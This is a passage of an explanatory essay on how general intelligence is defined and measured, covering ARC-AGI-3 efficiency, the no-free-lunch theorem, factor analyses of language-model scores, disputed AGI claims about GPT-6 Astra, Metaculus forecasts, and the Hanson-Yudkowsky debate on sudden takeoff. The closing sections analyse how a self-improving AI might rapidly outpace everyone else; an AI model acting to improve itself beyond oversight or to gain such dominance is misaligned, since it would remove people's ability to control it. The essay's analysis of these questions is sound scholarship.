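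ARC Prize points out that most of a participant's fee pays for their time, and suggests considering the brain's energy use instead. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours over a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game.

On these figures, Astra cost over 400,000 times as much as the brain's electricity. But Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and staff, so this ratio does not compare energy use alone. If electricity made up only 1% of the price, Astra would have used about 16 kilowatt-hours a game, nearly 5,000 times as much as the player's brain. The true share is unknown, but unless it is extremely small, the brain used less energy.

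Training is the hardest resource to compare. The action count starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything a model read or practised beforehand, including any similar games. It also leaves out people's earlier experience, which for an adult includes decades of moving objects around and perhaps years of playing video games. Chollet's formula would count useful prior knowledge, but nobody has measured it for models or people.

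Some researchers have tested how well a system can do with very little training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on nothing but ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a later model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. These results suggest that a model can solve many of the puzzles without training on vast amounts of internet text.

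Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain a puzzle's examples, using pattern-finders that its makers wrote for it. AlexNot solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, while the 2025 competition winner solved 24% of the private ones for $0.20 each. If intelligence were measured as score divided by cost, AlexNot would be about 3,000 times as intelligent as the winner, although it solved a smaller share of its puzzles.

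Yudkowsky's ratio of optimisation to resources has the same fault. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* avoids it by plotting each system's score against its cost. Like Yudkowsky's partial ordering, the plot leaves some pairs unranked. For example, Astra needed fewer actions than the human players but cost more. Ranking such a pair requires deciding how much an action is worth in dollars.

### Is AI reasoning tied to what a model already knows?

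In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that AI systems could take over a domain if the underlying model already knew enough about it and there was an exact way to check the answers. The foundation thought this showed that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain, and said that human reasoning does not.

The claim about people is too strong, because a doctor usually reasons better about symptoms than about contracts. The claim about AI fitted the evidence at the time. The leading models all scored below 1% on the games, which used no specialist knowledge, so the models couldn't rely on what they had read.

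Astra's results five months later count against the first condition. Its designers couldn't have taught it the rules of the private games unless the games had leaked, yet it usually discovered those rules in fewer actions than people needed. OpenAI's experiment suggests that some of the earlier low scores reflected poor memory as well as poor reasoning. Better memory doesn't explain all the improvement, because Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness.

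A defender of the April view could reply that developers had five months to generate and check thousands of similar games and train models on them, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. The foundation tries to test only models that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't easily check what a company used in training. If Astra practised on such games, its low action count would partly reflect experience that the human players didn't have.

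A game from another source would be a useful check. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model used OpenAI's coding program Codex as its harness. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a lot about the original.

The second condition still holds. A game shows the player when a level is complete, so even a model that knows nothing about the game gets a reliable signal of success. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show how a model would learn a job in which nobody can tell for months whether the work was good.

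### Why full marks don't prove general intelligence

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had met this standard. It repeated this after Astra's result, though it considered that result a large step forward. Its two main reasons are that all the games share one narrow format, and that each has a definite goal and fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. By contrast, a discount that worked for a new shop manager last week may fail this week, and the manager may also have to decide whether higher profits or loyal customers matter more.

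ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, which Faisal says will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas. The organisers think that AI systems can now work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and give the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude as an example. The proof is far beyond anything in the games, but its goal was clear from the start and a proof can be checked.

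Testers could measure a model's ability to invent by asking it for a new way of training AI systems that works as well as a method people recently invented and the model has never seen. They could score the model by the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. If the human method raised a system's score from 50 to 70 and the model's method raised it from 50 to 55, the model would get 25%.

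This would be harder than the games because trying every option would take far too many resources, and a promising result in a small experiment may not hold in a larger one. It would still give the model something definite to measure, so unclear goals couldn't explain a failure.

Testers would have to keep finding new inventions, because a model trained after the inventors published their method might already know it.

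The comparison would also favour people, because it would use a method that worked and ignore any researchers who tried to improve training and failed. Comparing the models with a typical researcher would require giving several researchers the same problem and budget without telling them the answer.

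## Is any intelligence general, or only a collection of skills?

Some researchers think that no system, human or artificial, is really general. They often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all search methods, including random guessing, perform equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems.

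### Two places to look

Suppose someone is looking for a 1. There are two places to look, A and B, and each holds either a 0 or a 1.

| Arrangement | A | B | Checking A first | Checking B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Fails | Finds a 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Finds a 1 | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Finds a 1 | Finds a 1 |

If the four arrangements are equally likely, either choice finds a 1 at the first attempt two times in four.

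The first look also gives no information about the other place. Someone who finds a 1 at A knows that the arrangement is 3 or 4, but B holds a 0 in one of these and a 1 in the other. The same is true with a million places. However many the searcher has checked, the rest could still hold anything, so the searcher can't use experience to predict what they hold.

This result depends on counting every arrangement equally. If arrangement 2 never occurred, checking A first would succeed in two cases out of three and checking B first in only one. As *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* notes, the theorem holds only if shuffling the places leaves the probabilities unchanged.

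Real problems rarely meet that condition. Someone in a cold, dark room can find the radiator by walking towards warmer air, because the temperature at one spot is close to the temperature a step away. In most of the arrangements the theorem covers, neighbouring spots would have unrelated temperatures, so walking towards warmer air would be no better than wandering.

Yudkowsky gave this reply when he proposed his definition in 2008, writing that people operate in the domain of "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", meaning universes orderly enough to contain patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues supported the point with experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that real data are far simpler than random data and that neural networks favour simple patterns. Even networks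 designed for images could find patterns in unrelated kinds of data.

The reply shows that one method can do well on a wide range of real problems, but not that a general method will beat a specialised one at the task it was designed for. Whether it will depends on how much structure different problems share, which can't be deduced from the theorem.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS" and that human generality is an illusion. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many we can't imagine.

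LeCun's main example was chess. He said that people are terrible at it compared with computers, because they can't remember enough possible sequences of moves.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. He called a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation another computer can.

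He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He was impressed that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), written with Goldfeder, Wyder and a third co-author. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine. They argue that even if it is, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

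The comparison with Turing machines proves little. An old office computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. We still need to explain how much a person can learn in one lifetime with one brain.

LeCun's argument has a similar weakness. Most of the problems that people can't solve are like finding the warmest spot in a room where temperatures are random, and failing at those is no great handicap. His chess example also concerns how well people do something more than how many things they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player in history, is "actually any good at chess", since programs beat him easily, but those losses don't show how many other things he could learn.

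The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Both accept that people can learn a great variety of useful things, but not everything.

### Adaptability as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the aim of AI research with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

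This view resembles Chollet's definition, except that it opposes using human performance as the yardstick. An AI that practises against itself can surpass the human level without imitating anyone, so on this view, tests based on people may measure the wrong thing.

Requiring adaptability is more practical than requiring every skill at once. A person who could learn any of a hundred trades may need to spend time and memory on only two. A system that had to excel at all hundred from the start would need far more training, most of which might never be useful.

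But the proposal keeps most of what people mean by generality. A system that could learn to beat people at any human task would be more general than OpenAI's charter requires. Goldfeder and colleagues also do not say what makes a task useful, so their definition still needs a list of tasks or a way to choose them. Speed also depends on hardware as well as the ability to learn.

### Is a specialist always better?

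The proposal rests on the factual claim that specialised systems will outperform general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins. They expect that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would be worse at each task than a specialist, unless it contained separate specialised parts. Their reasons are limited resources and negative transfer.

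Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, had raised a similar doubt in 2014 in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He imagined systems with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the three scores multiplied together, so a serious weakness in any one is costly. He then supposed that these three systems take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
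|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The social specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. Combining specialists may not help either. Armstrong supposed that combining the social specialist with an equally strong spatial one might produce scores of only 21, 21 and 5, because their ways of thinking fit together badly. The combination's power would be 2,205, less than either specialist's alone.

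The example shows that specialists could win, but its figures for the effort of building each system are invented. A system with 14 for each ability would have a power of 2,744, so the generalist would win if that system took the same effort to build. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible, but wanted people to consider that it might be much harder to achieve than they assumed.

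He also argued from history. AI researchers had hoped for general intelligence since 1956, but had succeeded mainly with narrow systems for things like chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving. This argument is much weaker today. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose language model that people also use for programming and ordinary writing. Specialisation still helps with some tasks, but a system can do outstanding work in a subject without being built only for that subject.

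### One mechanism or many?

A system can be general without having a single general mechanism inside it. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* calls general intelligence "compact" if one efficient method can handle most real problems without being a collection of narrower methods. The alternative is an ensemble, in which many narrow methods each handle a few kinds of problem and something chooses or creates the right one. Which of these is true affects how quickly AI could improve, because improving a single method might raise performance everywhere.

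A commenter on the essay pointed out three possibilities, using the analogy of a caretaker who has to open doors. A compact intelligence is like a master key that opens every door. A fixed collection of skills is like a ring of keys that opens only certain doors, and it can't cope with anything far from what it already covers. A system that builds a new specialised skill whenever it needs one is like a set of tools for cutting a new key for each lock.

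The essay argues that the human brain is an ensemble. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the opposite effect. Babies also become more specialised as they grow. At six months, they tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. With enough practice, people seem to develop dedicated circuits for skills such as typing or playing the piano.

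This is good evidence that adult brains have specialised parts, but it doesn't show that a different process made each part. In people born blind, the region that normally handles sight can support other tasks, such as reading Braille. That suggests some of the brain's learning machinery can build more than one kind of skill.

The key-cutting account, in which general intelligence is the ability to learn separate skills, seems the best of the three for people, provided that some skills are innate. It also fits the experiments in which chess lessons improved chess and little else. Learning one skill doesn't give someone another, although it may make them better at learning. AlphaZero's training method similarly produced a separate network for each game.

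An intelligence of this kind is a collection of skills, but its ability to add new ones is general. A system that couldn't add new skills would be only a collection.

### One factor behind AI scores

Researchers have also looked for a general ability, equivalent to the *g* factor, in language models' test scores. They treat each model like a person taking a set of mental tests, and apply factor analysis or a closely related method to the scores.

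Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed hundreds of models. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), used the few models with scores on all five of his chosen tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a third analysis. The most recent analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used a public leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests of paid work and counts the same model separately at different reasoning settings.

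| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that one quantity accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The usual figure for people is 40% to 50%. The methods differ a little, but in each analysis the models that did well on one test tended strongly to do well on the others.

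Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". They thought their tests were too alike, which would inflate the figure, and that general intelligence should show up in spatial as well as verbal tests.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has started to break up. On four tests, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when models that reason at length began to appear. The second figure comes from only four models, so one unusual model could change it greatly. Zhu's much larger 2026 sample still has a dominant factor, though on different tests.

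### What size and effort can explain

Suppose several schools all teach French, woodwork and swimming. One gives a week of lessons in each subject, another a month and another a year. Pupils who had a year of lessons will probably be best at all three subjects, and those who had a week will probably be worst. Scores in the three subjects will correlate strongly across the schools, even though learning French doesn't help anyone swim.

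AI developers create a similar pattern when they give a larger model more training on nearly everything. In Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the main factor in language models' test scores appears to be largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

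So size explains some of the correlation but leaves a good deal unexplained. Krakauer suggests other causes that don't require a shared ability. For example, models learn from much of the same internet text, and developers try to improve their scores on the same well-known tests. Later models also tend to be better at everything than early ones.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the main factor's share of the variation shared by the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because newer models benefit from better training methods as well as greater size, and some of those methods might improve a real general ability.

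A better test would be to train several models of the same size, with the same amount of computation, on different mixtures of subjects. If extra mathematics training then raised scores in law and biology, model size couldn't be the reason.

### Putting every model on one scale

A single number can be useful even if nobody knows why the scores correlate. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Not every model takes every test, so Epoch uses the overlapping results to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Chess ratings similarly let us compare two players who have never played each other, if they have played some of the same opponents. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief*.

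The index is built on the assumption that one scale is enough, so its neat ranking isn't evidence that AI ability has only one dimension. Epoch AI also reported that month that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. But Fable did clearly better on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

Zhu measured how much such a number leaves out by predicting each model's scores on four tests of paid work from its scores on the other tests. A simple average of those other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The average therefore summarises these tests well but loses some information that helps with prediction.

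### Capability without generality

Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it can't detect a weakness that they all share. It also doesn't measure how general any single model is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues proposed such a measure in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot how often a system succeeds at each level. The system's capability is the area under this curve. Its generality is high if it succeeds at nearly everything up to a certain difficulty and fails at nearly everything harder.

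Suppose there are five levels of difficulty with ten tasks in each.

| Tasks passed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Specialist | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The generalist and the specialist have the same capability, but the generalist can do every easy task, while the specialist fails some easy tasks and passes some very hard ones. A total or average score would not show this difference.

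The measure's results depend heavily on the standard of difficulty used. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend from behind is the reverse. If difficulty is measured by human success rates, a machine with an unusual mix of abilities will look less general than it would on a scale based on machines.

Current AI models have some weaknesses at tasks that people find easy. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try.

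Some of this fall could come from occasional slips. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try will get five in a row right about 86% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. A careful person who misreads one question in thirty would do about as well under the same rule.

Other results suggest a particular weakness in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and benefited far less than text from extra reasoning. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can do at its best, not at its worst. They chose questions that a model had already got wrong, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower. But the exam shows that outstanding results on hard problems don't guarantee competence at every easy one.

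### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect this mixture to last. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. Dogs are fairly familiar, octopuses less so, and AI systems are the strangest, because their machinery and history differ from ours.

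Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that one could reduce it to a single scale without arbitrary choices. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally sensible weights could give a very different answer.

A single absurd mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they are stupid. The same applies to successes, so a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

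This argument is persuasive, and *Humanity's First Exam* fits it well. One possible reply is that abilities correlate more strongly than the argument implies. A single scale would lose a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, and among language models they are strong. But those correlations only help to compare one model with another. They don't determine where a person belongs on the scale, and the tests leave out much of what people do, such as tying a shoelace.

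A better reply is that many comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. Suppose two systems have these scores on four types of task:

| | Writing | Planning | Mathematics | Grasping objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| System Y | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25 |

If writing, planning and mathematics have equal weights, Y scores higher than X overall only when grasping objects has more than 92% of the total weight. Few people would choose such weights, so we can reasonably call X more generally capable even without an agreed scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

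The choice of weights matters much more when each side has large advantages over the other, as with today's AI models and people. The models come out ahead if most of the weight goes to mathematics and factual recall, and people come out ahead if it goes to seeing and handling objects.

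## What does the choice of definition change in forecasts and claims of AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days the heads of two large technology companies had suggested that AGI was here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that this was a claim about history, and that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman went further in an interview, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived."

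According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. In March, though, Huang had been answering an interviewer who supplied a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Without a definition, a claim like this is almost impossible to refute. If a critic finds something that Astra can't do, the person making the claim can answer that AGI doesn't require it.

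### One model, several standards

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, responded by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. The table combines part of the society's comparison with evidence on some of the definitions discussed earlier.

| Standard | Evidence on Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game: conversation that people can't tell from a human's | None cited, only results from earlier GPT models | Not tested |
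| Lovelace Test: creating something its designers can't account for | None cited, only results from earlier GPT models | Not tested |
| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | ARC Prize doesn't claim so |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most valuable work | No result from OpenAI on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks | Open |
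| *A Definition of AGI*: ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No published score | Not tested |

The gap in the fourth row is surprising because that row gives OpenAI's own definition. According to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes, whether Astra meets that definition is still an open question.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra was rated about 80 points below its predecessor on the testing company Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Astra would win about 39% of head-to-head comparisons with its predecessor. This doesn't show how Astra compares with human professionals, but it is surprising given the claim that Astra began the age of machines that outperform people at work.

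OpenAI did publish many other scores, from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) to 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't establish whether Astra is better than a person, because they don't show how people would do on the same tasks.

The AGI Society also asks which system deserves the credit. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the claims about AGI, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery of the proof is therefore not evidence that Astra is AGI.

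Aguilera Briones had earlier similarly tested a general version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance, and failed under those based on a profile of mental abilities or on efficient learning. He could not settle it under definitions based on economic work, because nobody had shown that the systems could replace workers. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 strengthen the claim under a learning definition but add little support under an economic one.

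Aguilera Briones also argues that whoever sets the definition decides when people can say AGI has arrived, which can affect share prices, contracts and regulation. OpenAI sells the model, and Nvidia sells the chips such models run on. That doesn't make their claims false, but he compares a definition from a company with a financial stake in it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

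### Why researchers disagree about the same models

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made the case in 2023, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas starts from the fact that a language model, like a chess engine, trains on one narrow task. The model's task is to predict the next word, and doing this well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Working out who committed the murder, for example, helps a model predict the last word of a detective story. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can acquire a much wider range of abilities.

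Musser points out that language doesn't work this way in people. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, so one can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet, or use as much computing power as current models do to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.

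Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every fact about a model and still give different verdicts, because Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of things it can do and Bach looks at how much data it needed to learn them. Bach has a good reason to care about efficiency, since a system that needs a large body of text to learn each new subject will be of little use where no such text exists. But his standard is too strict as a test of whether a system is general, because people are general and would fail a test that required them to learn from far less reading than they do now.

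After using Astra in his own work, Ben Goertzel told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. Speed might be enough to meet the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI, because an employer may not care whether a faster worker is original, but it would not be enough to meet Bennett's, which requires an artificial scientist.

Marcus was more impressed than his reply to Huang suggests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he was pleased that the model built explicit descriptions of the games it was playing, an approach he had spent years urging researchers to work on. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop was also cautious, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

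Forrester, a consultancy, thinks the critics are changing their criteria for AGI. Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which defines it by the abilities of a well-educated adult. But after Huang's post he referred to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, under which completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester says several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, intelligence far beyond the human level.

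This criticism seems fair. One of the ten tasks is to make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, which hardly any well-educated adults have done. A system could satisfy the definition that Marcus signed and still fail to meet the terms of the bet. But companies can change the standard too, by announcing AGI after a good result on a test whose designers say it can't prove AGI.

### Two forecasting questions and their dates

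The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, and each lists the tasks a system must complete. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* presents the two lists side by side.

| | First "weakly general" AI | First "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
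| Knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a word such as "it" refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Last task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using robotic hands or something similar |
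| Median forecast | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Metaculus showed the same medians in July 2026, so they may not take Astra into account.

Both questions treat AGI as breadth and use a short list of tasks to represent all the others. The weaker question also draws slightly on the learning-based definition, because it limits practice at the Atari game and allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. The stronger one adds a physical skill, building a model car, although Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills and *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves them out. Some of the three years between the medians may therefore reflect when forecasters expect a robot to be able to build the car.

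In February 2026, Wharton AI researcher Ethan Mollick suggested that language models had already done three of the four tasks in the weaker question. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) lists them as GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. If he is right, the forecast now depends mostly on when someone gets a suitable model to play a 1980s video game. However, a different model passed each test, and the question requires a single system to do all four tasks.

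The requirement for a single system is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs. But a developer could pass by training one language model further on all four tasks. The result would be a single system, and nobody would know whether it could do a fifth task.

The two medians have also moved by very different amounts. In October 2025, the median for the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 17 October 2027, only six weeks later than it is now. The median for the stronger question was June 2033, about two years and seven months later than it is now. Someone who followed only the weaker question would think forecasters had learned almost nothing in that time.

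In a third Metaculus question, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and only 357 people answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for the stronger AGI question. Still, it would be strange for a superintelligence to arrive before a system that can hold a two-hour conversation and put together a model car, so "general" evidently means something different in each question.

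### What counts as news

A definition also affects which results should change a forecast. According to Pixel Magazine, François Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier after Astra's release because progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted. The magazine gives no new date.

If progress is twice as fast, something Chollet expected to take six more years would take three. But he changed his mind because of ARC-AGI-3, the most relevant evidence for someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning.

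A forecaster interested in performance across a range of familiar work could have used Artificial Analysis's index, which tests knowledge, programming and understanding of text. Astra scored 61 on it, the same as its predecessor, so anyone relying on that index would have had no reason to change their forecast. Epoch AI's index gave a third result, with Astra in first place at 169. Pixel Magazine attributes the differences partly to the indexes measuring different things and partly to missing results. At the time, Epoch had only one programming score for Astra.

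### Would general intelligence arrive suddenly?

Definitions also matter to an older dispute about how fast AI will improve and who will control it. In late 2008, soon after Yudkowsky proposed his definition of intelligence, he and Robin Hanson debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means such a sudden takeoff.

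If intelligence is one compact ability that carries over to every domain, improving it raises performance everywhere at once, and whoever finds the crucial improvement first might gain an enormous lead. If it consists of many separate skills, each has to be developed separately, so progress should be gradual and shared among many companies.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving other tools. It keeps its best inventions to itself and uses them to make better ones, until it can enter and dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

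The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave an audience its first look at a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

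He then said that one competitor's lead is likely to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if competitors can learn from one another or share standards. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life because information leaked more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list but added others, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mind that improves its own design becomes better at designing the next improvement, whereas a better computer mouse saves its designers some time.

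How much an AI can improve itself depends heavily on the strength of this feedback. Suppose its first unit of improvement enables r further units, which enable r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total improvement is 1 ÷ (1 − r) units.

| r | Total improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 units |
| 0.9 | 10 units |
| 0.99 | 100 units |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Raising the feedback strength r from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 units, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. An AI could therefore improve suddenly even if r rose slowly. Real improvements would eventually reach physical limits, and the example leaves out how long each round takes. In effect, Hanson argues that r is low for any one team because most of the insights it needs will come from outsiders.

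### What AlphaGo Zero showed

The two returned to the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. This program came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero and played only Go. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. DeepMind had thrown away the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over many centuries, used a simpler design than before, and got a stronger player. This suggested that a good general design could matter more than a lot of accumulated knowledge.

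Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero showed much less. Computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools with superhuman performance for decades, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. None of these had brought machines close to general intelligence. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one they would need, or close to the last.

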